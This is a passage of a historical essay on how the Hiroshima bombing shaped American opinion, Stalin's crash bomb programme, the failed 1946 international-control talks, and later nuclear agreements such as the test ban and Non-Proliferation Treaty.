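General Groves also censored what scientists published about radiation. When the University of Rochester released a report on the medical side of the bomb project, he allowed it to mention the effects on health and heredity but not to specify them. The scientists knew how much radiation would kill a person but were not allowed to reveal it. A newspaper editorial at the time complained that this secrecy was holding back cancer research.

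According to American Heritage, many Americans imagined that the bomb killed more quickly and cleanly than other weapons. Americans already knew from the First World War what poison gas did to people. In August 1945, half of them opposed using it on the Japanese even if it would reduce American casualties, while 85% approved of the atomic bomb.

Only a third of the people in Eberhart's interviews remembered seeing a film or newsreel about the bomb. Those who had seen one often said it had given them the best idea of the bomb's destructiveness. This somewhat supports the view that people need to see the harm, though a newsreel of ruins and a mushroom cloud would not have shown burns or radiation sickness.

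John Hersey's "Hiroshima" filled the 31 August 1946 issue of *The New Yorker*. He told the story of the attack through six survivors, and many readers learned for the first time what it had been like to be there. The critic Mary McCarthy objected that he had treated the bomb like an earthquake and had not asked who was responsible for using it.

Hersey's article came too late to influence the plans for control. Baruch and Gromyko had presented theirs in June, and Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. Most Americans had not yet read about the suffering in Hiroshima when the United States proposed international control, so it is hard to argue that the suffering persuaded them to propose it.

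The polls give little sign that Hersey's article made the public more willing to share control of the bomb. In Graham's figures, support for keeping the secret rose from 68% in April 1946 to 75% in October, two months after the article appeared. The worsening quarrel with Moscow could have hidden an effect in the other direction.

Americans did become less positive about the bomb itself. Time reported a later Gallup poll in which 55% thought developing it had been a good idea, down from 69% in September 1945. But 70% wanted to keep making bombs, up from 61% in May 1946. Some people must have come to regret the bomb but still wanted the United States to make more.

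American Heritage goes further and claims that approval of the bombing fell by half within two years, but it doesn't identify the poll. The claim is probably wrong, because Graham found continued public support for the decision in surveys from the late 1940s to the 1980s, and Gallup still recorded 53% approval in 1990.

A minority always objected to the bombings. The Federal Council of Churches called them "morally indefensible", and *The Christian Century* published "America's Atomic Atrocity" on 29 August 1945, a year before Hersey's *Hiroshima*. Wellerstein (2013), in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, describes American ambivalence as nearly immediate. The critics mattered enough for Groves to offer Stimson several drafts of a public defence in November 1946. But they were arguing about whether the United States should have used the bomb, and someone who opposed its use could still want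 the country to keep the atomic secret.

### The Bikini tests

In July 1946, after moving the islanders away from Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States exploded two more atomic bombs there, with warships as the targets. The Army and Navy wanted to know whether fleets could survive in an atomic war, and the Army Air Forces were determined not to let the Navy run the experiment alone.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Senate's atomic energy committee, wanted an international audience there. According to Leviero, he thought the world's statesmen had to be impressed with the horror of the weapon. He also hoped the invitation would show goodwill that could lead to international control. Observers from countries on the UN commission, including the Soviet Union, attended.

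McMahon's idea resembles the demonstration that the Franck Report had proposed a year earlier. But by July 1946 the United States had already used the bomb on two cities, so the tests could not show what a demonstration alone would have done. They were also a poor way to show the bomb's horror, since nobody was on the ships. The first explosion came only 17 days after Baruch had asked other countries to give up atomic weapons.

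Many Americans were surprised that the bombs did not sink more ships, but surveys show little change in how much they feared the bomb. Eberhart compared interviews from before and after the tests and found that people still put the bomb in a class of its own. Only about 1% thought others had exaggerated its dangers. Graham also found that opinion on control stayed mostly stable through the tests, despite enormous press coverage.

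Franck's opponents had worried that a harmless explosion would not impress anyone. Bikini gives them some support, because a real test left many people underwhelmed by what they saw. But it did not undo those people's existing beliefs about the bomb, which came largely from Hiroshima.

### Spies, the Atomic Energy Act and the Joint Chiefs

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed a spy ring. The public learned of the case in February 1946, when Canada began making arrests. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada and had given Soviet agents samples of uranium.

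McMahon's committee was still working on a law to govern atomic energy. His original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which became a section on its "control" in the Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed. The Act put a civilian commission in charge of the American programme, but also made it a crime, punishable in the worst cases by death, to pass on secret atomic data with intent to harm the United States. It banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place.

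The spy case helped those who wanted tighter secrecy, but the demand for it already existed. In August 1945, before any news of spies, 73% of Americans opposed putting the secret of the bomb under UN control. People could also have drawn the opposite lesson from the case, that the secret was already leaking and was worth less than they had thought.

The Act's ban applied to Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb, as well as to the Soviet Union, so rivalry with the Soviet Union does not fully explain the Act either. Congress was protecting a national possession from every other country. However, a later international agreement, if Congress approved it, would override any part of the Act that conflicted with it.

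Military leaders were less hostile to international control than one might expect. Early in 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff began their advice on the new UN commission with America's own vulnerability. They argued that atomic weapons would work best against highly developed countries with concentrated industries, such as the United States. A few bombs could kill millions of people, and no defence could guarantee the safety of vital targets. They concluded that the United States should take the lead in seeking international control before other countries had the bomb.

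The scientists were telling the public nearly the same thing. The Joint Chiefs even called a world state the ultimate solution, though one "as yet apparently unattainable".

They differed from the scientists on what to do in the meantime. They saw no realistic inspection system that would stop a capable country from building bombs in secret, and wrote that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". They therefore wanted safeguards settled before the United States disclosed any specialized technology, and opposed exchanging information on raw materials for the time being. "Progress should not be hurried," they advised. Until safeguards existed, the country would need forward bases and a striking force ready to counterattack.

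Going slowly seemed acceptable to the Joint Chiefs because they expected the monopoly to last. They thought a great power would need fifteen to twenty years to make atomic explosives without foreign equipment, or five to seven with it. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts expected the Soviet Union to take only four or five years, while Groves and Bush estimated about twenty. The Joint Chiefs' longer figure may have come from Groves's office, which was consulted on their paper. If they had believed the four-to-five-year estimate, their own argument for acting before others had the bomb would have been much more urgent.

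### Fear of the bomb and distrust of Moscow

Americans' expectations of another war rose only slightly after Hiroshima. In polls that Jackson reprinted, the share who expected the United States to fight another war within 25 years was 36% in March 1945, 42% in July and 44% in September. Most of the increase came before the public knew about the bomb.

Trust in the Soviet Union changed much more. In polls from July 1942 to September 1945, according to Graham, an average of 48% of Americans expected it to cooperate with the United States. The average fell to 37% between October 1945 and the end of 1946, and to 22% from early 1947 to 1949. Eberhart's interviewers found that people who wanted to keep the secret, or who complained that Washington was giving in too much, often had misgivings about Russia.

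Many Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb before most of the trust in Moscow disappeared, so their wish probably came more from the bomb's apparent success and the feeling that it belonged to the United States than from distrust. Distrust of Moscow then made it harder to imagine a deal in which the United States would give up the bomb. The destruction helped both the Joint Chiefs and the scientists picture the danger to American cities, but they reasoned mainly from the weapon's power and the lack of a defence, which a test would also have revealed.

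In October 1947, 40% of Americans would have accepted international control if it meant destroying all the country's bombs. In October 1949, just after Truman announced the Soviet test that ended the American monopoly, 57% would have. Much of the increase may reflect a change in the question rather than the Soviet test. The 1949 version said that all other countries would have to destroy their bombs too, and people may have been readier to give up the bomb on that condition. The question about inspection mentioned other countries in both years, and support for inspection hardly changed, going from 79% to 77%.

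## How did the Soviet government respond, and did the bombing help to sink the talks?

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin turned a small research project into a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The bombing also seems to have made him more suspicious of the United States and less willing to compromise. But it probably did not prevent an agreement, because Stalin would very likely have wanted his own bomb however the Americans had revealed theirs.

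### The Soviet project before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists worked out much of the basic science on their own. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had openly published in Britain and calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of explosive material. Germany invaded before they could publish their result. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes this work in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). He thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spies, though more slowly.

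According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet researchers learned of American and German progress from a *New York Times* article in 1940, and by 1941 Soviet intelligence had turned to espionage. In October 1941 John Cairncross, a Briton spying for the Soviet Union, passed on his government's secret finding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. The Soviet government did not act on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief, suspected a trap.

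Stalin restarted the research a year later. *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, read the stolen British report and judged the bomb much more feasible than he had thought. He then drew up technical questions for the spies, according to the Wilson Center, and until August 1945 only he could properly assess what Klaus Fuchs and others sent back.

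But the project stayed small. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that it had perhaps 1,000 people in total in early 1945, and that in May Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more. Stalin had put Beria in charge in December 1944. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, takes the appointment as a sign that Stalin was determined not to let the United States get too far ahead. If he is right, Stalin was already competing with the Americans eight months before Hiroshima.

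### The decree of 20 August 1945

Stalin's new order put Beria in charge of a nine-member Special Committee, including Kurchatov and the physicist Peter Kapitza, to supervise all work on the bomb, from research to construction. The order, published in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), also set up a directorate to run the laboratories and factories. No other organisation could interfere with the directorate or ask about its work without special permission. Beria was to search for uranium in the Soviet Union, exploit deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and elsewhere, and organise more spying on foreign bomb work.

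Uranium was the most urgent problem, because in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. Khariton and a colleague had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found very large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, according to official figures cited by Holloway. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany. The Soviet Union committed these workers after losing some 26 or 27 million people in the war. Vladislav Zubok, another historian of Stalin's nuclear policy, estimates that the programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

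Hiroshima therefore enormously accelerated a Soviet bomb project that already existed. Without the decree, Kurchatov would have had a laboratory of about 1,400 people, no reliable supply of uranium and no factories.

It is harder to tell how much of this Stalin did because of the destruction. The decree does not mention Hiroshima, Japan or the United States, though an order of this kind did not need to include reasons. Stalin had known about the American project for years, and at Potsdam in July Truman had hinted that the weapon was ready. Stalin did not order a crash programme between that hint and the bombing, but this does not prove much, because the gap was only two weeks and he was about to enter the war against Japan.

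A demonstration on an empty island would also have proved that the bomb worked. And some of the help Soviet scientists received in August did not come from the attack. On 12 August the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov not to look for a specially Russian design. "All great inventions were initially crude," he said, giving the steam locomotive as an example. On 21 June, two days after Gromyko had proposed to the United Nations that every country give up atomic weapons, the Soviet government passed a secret resolution on developing two bombs. According to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946), one was a counterpart of the plutonium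 bomb tested in New Mexico and the other of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

### How Stalin interpreted the bombing

Holloway believes that Stalin saw the bombing mainly as pressure on Moscow. In *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, an interview for the television series American Experience, he explains that Soviet leaders thought the attack was unnecessary because Japan was already losing. They saw it as a cunning move to deny the Soviet Union its gains in the Far East and frighten it into accepting Western terms in Europe. Stalin responded by being more difficult, because he expected any concession to lead to demands for more.

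Soviet leaders may have suspected this even before the attack. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, later recalled Truman's hint at Potsdam: "it seemed to me he wanted to shock us". The historian Michael Gordin warns against relying too much on this memoir, in which Molotov places himself in a conversation where nobody else noticed him.

Stalin's behaviour over the next two months fits Holloway's account fairly well. On 16 August he asked Truman to let Soviet troops occupy part of Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, and Truman refused two days later. Stalin was so annoyed that he crossed out the word "President" on Truman's letter, but he called off the landing two days before it was due to begin. Radchenko thinks Stalin cancelled it to protect the territorial deal made at Yalta and stay on working terms with Washington, not because he feared the bomb.

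Stalin was less accommodating at the foreign ministers' meeting in London that September. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, told Molotov that if he kept stalling, Byrnes would "pull out an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov did not seem impressed. He kept refusing the Americans a say in Romania and Bulgaria and even asked for bases in the Mediterranean. Stalin encouraged him by cable to "display complete adamancy".

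Stalin may not have been as indifferent as he appeared. *The Nuclear Age* (Bischof, 2010) reviews an account by Campbell Craig and Radchenko in which Stalin believed the two bombs had destroyed the world's balance of power. If he did, he had good reason to hide that belief until he had a bomb of his own.

There is much less evidence that he took Hiroshima as a warning about atomic war, though the Soviet government had information about the destruction. Bischof reports that two military intelligence agents reached the ruins days before American investigators and sent home melted rock and a charred human hand. Three embassy staff went to Hiroshima on 14 September and later to Nagasaki, according to The Japan Times (2015).

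The embassy staff played down what they saw. Their report, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Atomic Bomb* (1945), argued that the Japanese press was exaggerating the bomb's power, as was to be expected when people were calling it the direct cause of Japan's defeat. The ambassador assured Moscow that "neither streetcar tracks nor things buried in the earth were damaged".

In November Stalin told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars. Radchenko connects this remark with the reassuring reports from Japan and concludes that Stalin wanted the bomb more as a mark of great-power status than for its military use. But according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Molotov circulated the embassy's report to Stalin only on 22 November, so it may have come too late to influence him. Stalin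 also had good reason to tell a nervous ally that the American weapon did not matter. His spending is better evidence of his views. It shows that he took the bomb very seriously, but not whether he cared more about fighting a war or about being able to resist American demands.

Radchenko argues that Hiroshima made the Cold War "practically inevitable". Much of his evidence for this strong claim is about Truman. In his account, having the bomb gave Truman the confidence to turn Stalin down over Hokkaido, and such refusals convinced Stalin that he could not deal with Truman. A successful test alone might have had nearly the same effect, since the Trinity test had already made Truman firmer with Moscow.

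### The talks from June to December 1946

Stalin agreed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in December 1945 without much interest in controlling the bomb. Bischof reports that Craig and Radchenko found Stalin was following the advice of Maxim Litvinov, a more moderate diplomat. They think he was offering only a "semblance of cooperation", because the commission would report to the Security Council, where he could veto anything.

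After Baruch and Gromyko presented their plans in June 1946, neither side changed its position much for months. According to Leneice Wu's 1972 study for Congress, a technical committee examined whether control was feasible and reported in the autumn, but the main quarrel was not technical. In its first detailed attack on the American plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, had a similar complaint. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

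By October the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, was worried. He wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose any kind of verification. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway describes the letter and the cables that followed.

On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly. He warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". The speech surprised American officials, who had expected a mild one.

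The Americans replied that Molotov's proposals did not cover control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add a call for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it two days later. He commented only that ordinary arms reductions should have separate inspectors, because their work would be temporary while the atomic inspectors' work would be permanent.

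Stalin's acceptance in principle of inspection, which he supposedly could not tolerate, is weak evidence that the talks came close to succeeding. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where a Soviet veto could presumably have stopped them. Molotov had suggested the change because the Americans were criticising the Soviet position, and he gave no details of what inspectors would be allowed to see. Holloway cautions that Stalin and Molotov's care over these proposals does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. He thinks they wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly and needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to do so.

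The two sides could still agree on general language. On 14 December a General Assembly committee unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments that used most of Molotov's wording. But when the commission voted on Baruch's proposals at the end of the month, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained while the other ten members voted in favour. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. The abstention was enough to stop the plan, since the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

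The talks continued for almost three more years without settling this. In November 1948, a draft directive for Soviet delegates still described a proposed system of production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. Wu dates the final suspension of the talks to November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

### Which causes mattered most

One way to rank the causes of the failure is to imagine removing each obstacle and leaving the others in place.

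| Cause, most important first | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|
| The American monopoly, and Stalin's decision to end it | The two sides would have had similar things to give up, but would still have needed to inspect each other |
| Inspection | Each side could have checked on the other, but the Soviet Union would still have had no bomb while the United States kept its own until a late stage |
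| The order of steps | Neither side would have had to take the bigger risk first, but Stalin would still have had to open his country to foreigners |
| Quarrels over Europe | Washington would have had less need of the bomb to offset the Soviet army, but Stalin's programme would already have been under way |
| Punishment without a veto | Very little, because the only real punishment for a great power was war |

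The American monopoly explains much of the rest. The order of steps was so hard to settle because one side had bombs and the other did not. The monopoly also gave Stalin a reason to build his own bomb, whatever his diplomats were saying in New York. Forty years later, in a passage that the Wilson Center quotes, Gromyko wrote that he was sure Stalin would never have stopped trying to build a Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. This is a late recollection, but Holloway reaches a similar judgement from the cables, and the secret resolution of June 1946 supports it.

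Inspection was nearly as serious a problem. To convince Washington that nobody was building bombs in secret, inspectors would have had to see so much that Moscow would have considered them a danger. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that inspectors could have revealed the location of Soviet plants to a country that might attack them, and that openness could have weakened the regime. Skobeltsyn expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American". I think inspection was a bigger problem than the order of steps, because a better timetable might have shared the risks more evenly but could not have made the leaders of a closed country comfortable with foreign inspectors.

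From 1945, quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and later Iran made Americans less willing to trust the Soviet Union. Zubok thinks Truman's cancellation of wartime aid may have encouraged Soviet leaders to act alone. Craig and Radchenko put more weight on the Canadian spy case, which they think made it politically impossible for Truman to offer to share atomic secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe find historians divided on how much Soviet spying affected American policy.

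Baruch spent most of his effort on the veto, the issue that mattered least. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he could no longer compromise on it because he had told the American public so often how important it was.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that better-informed policymakers could have saved the talks. International control might have needed a much bigger change, such as rough equality in both conventional and nuclear forces, or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power. They also mention Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

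I find this argument convincing, though they acknowledge having much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side. The argument also leaves open whether the bombing was one of the causes. If several things were each enough to prevent an agreement, the attack on Japan may have added to the distrust without changing the result.

### Did the attack on Japan cause the distrust?

Franck and his colleagues had predicted that a surprise attack would shock other countries and destroy the trust needed for an agreement. The best evidence that this happened would be a private Soviet document that gave the attack on the two cities as a reason to reject American terms, but none of the Soviet papers that Holloway and Radchenko quote does so.

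Soviet officials objected on other grounds. Skobeltsyn feared American domination of the control body, *Pravda* objected to continued bomb production, and the passages of Molotov's speech that Holloway quotes are about the monopoly. Gromyko's draft treaty would have made violations a "crime against humanity". Hiroshima may have influenced that wording, but it applied to future acts and did not accuse the United States of a past one. A public speech condemning the bombing would be weaker evidence than a private cable, because the subject was obviously useful to Soviet diplomats as propaganda.

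Holloway's interview with American Experience comes closest to supporting the prediction. If Stalin thought the United States had bombed a nearly defeated country to intimidate him, then the bombing did add to his distrust, and the monopoly alone would not explain it. But Holloway quotes no Soviet document for this in the interview. Franck's group expected an indiscriminate weapon to shock Russia, whereas in Holloway's account Stalin was offended by what he took to be the motive for using it.

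A demonstration would have made that suspicion harder to hold, because the United States would not have killed anyone to make its point, though the demonstration could still have looked like pressure.

A separate question, raised in the Carnegie Corporation article, is whether Stalin's attitude would have softened if the Americans had told him more about their plans to develop and use the bomb. More openness might have helped a little, but he had known since the early 1940s that his allies were hiding their project, and he was hiding his own from them. By December 1944 he had put his security chief in charge of the Soviet project, which does not suggest that he was waiting for his allies to offer cooperation.

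The bombing probably increased Stalin's distrust, but there is only weak evidence that this made him refuse international control, and he had other reasons to refuse.

### Szilard's view in 1947

Leo Szilard, whose ideas had helped to shape the Franck Report, still maintained in his 1947 *Letter to Stalin* that "the existence of the bomb and the manner in which it was used" had made a settlement more difficult. He added that most of the scientists who had worked on atomic energy had seen this from the start.

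Szilard had opposed the bombing, so he had a reason to see events as proving him right. He also named two causes without trying to separate them. He gave no evidence that Soviet leaders were reacting to how the bomb was used, and most of the article is about how to end the deadlock. He wanted Stalin to speak to the American people by radio every month and set out a complete postwar settlement. Szilard had asked the US attorney general for permission to send the letter privately but did not get it, so he published the letter.

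The argument that Stalin wanted the bomb anyway is a good answer to the claim that the attack prevented a treaty, but it doesn't fully answer Szilard, who claimed only that a settlement had become more difficult. He was writing about Soviet-American relations in general, and the bombing may have done more harm to these than to the chances of a treaty. If it convinced Stalin that he had to be stubborn to avoid looking weak, it could have made every other negotiation harder, including the ones over Europe.

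### How the forecasts of 1945 turned out

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. According to the Carnegie Council (2010), it was roughly as powerful as the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The test settled one of the Franck Report's forecasts, and the history of the talks helps to judge several others.

| Forecast made in 1945 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
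| The arms race would be under way the morning after the bomb's first appearance (Franck and colleagues) | Stalin ordered a crash programme 14 days after Hiroshima, but had started a small project in 1942 | Right about the speed, though the race had quietly begun |
| Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start (Franck and colleagues) | The Soviet test came just over four years after Hiroshima | Almost exactly right |
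| They might need eight to ten years to catch up (Franck and colleagues) | By 1955 the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, but it had far fewer weapons | Partly right |
| The Soviet Union was unlikely to have no uranium (Franck and colleagues) | It found enough, at first mostly in Eastern Europe | Right in effect |
| A surprise attack would deeply shock Russia (Franck and colleagues) | Soviet leaders apparently saw it as pressure, and their embassy played down the damage | Little evidence for it |
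| Only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement (Franck and colleagues) | Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, and Washington would not give up its bombs until control was working | Mostly wrong |
| Military use would improve international prospects (scientists with whom the Scientific Panel sided) | Stalin became harder to deal with | Wrong about relations with Moscow |
| The monopoly would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with (Byrnes) | Molotov refused to give way in London | Wrong |
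| No agreements would help (Teller) | The talks failed | Right about 1946 |

Stalin was plainly racing for a bomb from August 1945. The Carnegie Council dates the start of the arms race "in earnest" to the Soviet test, which would make the first forecast four years too early, but that date leaves out the race to build the first Soviet bomb.

Franck and his colleagues judged science and industry better than politics. They understood what Soviet physicists could do, but they assumed that governments wanted an agreement and lacked only the trust to make one. They may also have been a little lucky in estimating how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. They did not know how much information Soviet spies had taken, which should have made their estimate too long, and they may not have allowed for how badly the war had damaged the economy, which should have made it too short.

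They were still much closer than many American defence planners. One US war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many officials doubted that the Soviet Union could get enough good uranium. In 1948, a year before the Soviet Union tested its bomb, General Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

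## Did Hiroshima lead to nuclear agreements later on?

Hiroshima probably did not lead directly to any of the main nuclear agreements of the next three decades. The first came twelve years later, and each had a more recent cause, such as radioactive fallout or the spread of the bomb to more countries. The destruction seems to have done more to discourage leaders from using nuclear weapons again, though scholars disagree about how much of that restraint was moral.

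### What came just before each agreement

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich describes as "too simple" the common story that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates support her view.

| Agreement | Years after Hiroshima | Nearer trigger | Evidence for the trigger |
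|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | 12 | The arms race, and Eisenhower's wish to promote peaceful atomic energy | Strong for the American proposal, but other countries joined for other reasons |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 | Fallout from tests, especially Castle Bravo in 1954, and later the Cuban missile crisis | Strong for fallout, moderate for the crisis |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | The spread of the bomb, especially China's test in 1964 and fears about West Germany | Strong for the spread in general, moderate for China's test |
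| First strategic arms limits, 1972 | 27 | A nuclear stalemate between the superpowers | Moderate for the stalemate, weak for the missile crisis |

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA, the idea for the speech came from a panel, including Oppenheimer, that was worried about the arms race and wanted the government to tell Americans more about the danger. The IAEA also says that Eisenhower first planned to talk about nuclear fears, but moved towards the benefits of atomic energy over several months of drafting and added the agency himself at a late stage.

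Röhrlich thinks Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to draw attention away from its military uses. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the Soviet government joined the agency for political influence and scientific collaboration. The Soviet government also supported India and other developing countries when they opposed safeguards, the checks meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Many countries joined mainly for technical help, according to a review by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024).

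These motives had little to do with the ruined cities. The agency was also much weaker than the authority the Americans had proposed in 1946, because it did not own the world's dangerous plants. It first applied safeguards in 1959, to a research reactor in Japan, and made its first inspection in 1962, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty has the clearest trigger of the four, a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo that the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The planners expected the force of 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that fallout reached inhabited islands more than 100 miles away and that the United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders.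 Fallout also hit the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the official danger area. The boat's return to port two weeks later made the test known to the world. One of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea in April, arguing that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. But Eisenhower was worried about America's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

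In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023).

The negotiators disagreed about inspection, as their predecessors had in 1946. In 1958, scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect almost any test in the air but would miss some underground tests and might not distinguish others from earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for eight to ten inspections a year, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a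 relatively weak position".

The three governments finally agreed on a treaty by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which ended most of the fallout without sending inspectors to anyone's territory. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but a failure as arms control, because the superpowers kept developing weapons through routine underground tests.

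The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came ten months before the treaty. Burr and Montford think it made both sides keener to reach an agreement. But the United States had already proposed, in 1959, 1961 and 1962, a ban that left out underground tests, and Khrushchev kept rejecting such a ban until late spring 1963. Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would put pressure on China, which was close to having a bomb. The crisis helps explain why the two sides settled in 1963, but the treaty's terms were a response to the fallout problem.

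Bravo killed far fewer people than Hiroshima, but it is much easier to connect to a treaty. One reason is that fallout affected people living far from any war. In 1959 it turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Governments could also largely solve the fallout problem without giving up any bombs. In 1946 they faced a much larger danger, but the proposed solution would have required them to give up their weapons or open their countries.

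Hiroshima probably made the reaction to Bravo stronger. The Japanese already had a deep aversion to nuclear weapons, and they knew what radiation sickness was. In April 1954 Tamaki Uemura, the president of the Japanese YWCA, wrote to Eisenhower's wife that American officials did not understand how the Japanese felt about its horrors. Burr and Montford add that the dangers of fallout were widely publicized when the "Hiroshima Maidens", a group of young women injured at Hiroshima, visited the United States for treatment. It is hard to say how much these women influenced the talks, but they gave Americans a human example of a danger most people knew only through measurements.

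### The spread of the bomb, and the limits of 1972

In 1959, Ireland proposed a UN resolution supporting a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and his government began discussing an agreement with Moscow before it signed the test ban. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The historian Francis Gavin argues that China's nuclear test did a lot to change American policy. His work, summarised in the Belfer Center's *International Security*, concentrates on the Gilpatric Committee, a group of outside advisers that President Lyndon Johnson appointed to consider the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee reported in 1965, three months after the test, and called for formal treaties, pressure on individual countries and a better example from the United States.

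Moscow was more worried about West Germany. The United States had proposed a shared NATO nuclear fleet, partly to satisfy the West Germans, and the Soviet government feared this would give West Germany too much control over nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports that serious work on a treaty had to wait until Washington dropped the plan in 1965. China's test seems to have made the treaty more urgent for the Americans, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union wanted one.

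The Non-Proliferation Treaty started from the premise that a nuclear war would be devastating. Hiroshima had helped to establish this, but by 1968 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and the danger was clear without the example of a much smaller weapon. Several governments accepted the premise but still objected to the treaty. Indira Gandhi wanted to keep India's option to build a bomb because of China and Pakistan, and Italian officials complained of "second-class status".

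The first limits on the superpowers' own arsenals came in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) attributes the arms control of this period partly to the stalemate between the superpowers and partly to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. The stalemate is the better explanation for 1972, because the crisis had happened ten years earlier. Unlike in 1946, both sides had large arsenals to bargain with and could count each other's launchers by satellite.

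### Tannenwald's argument for a nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald focuses less on treaties than on why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. She argues that a taboo developed after 1945, meaning a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong and dangerous, not just the fact that nobody has done it.

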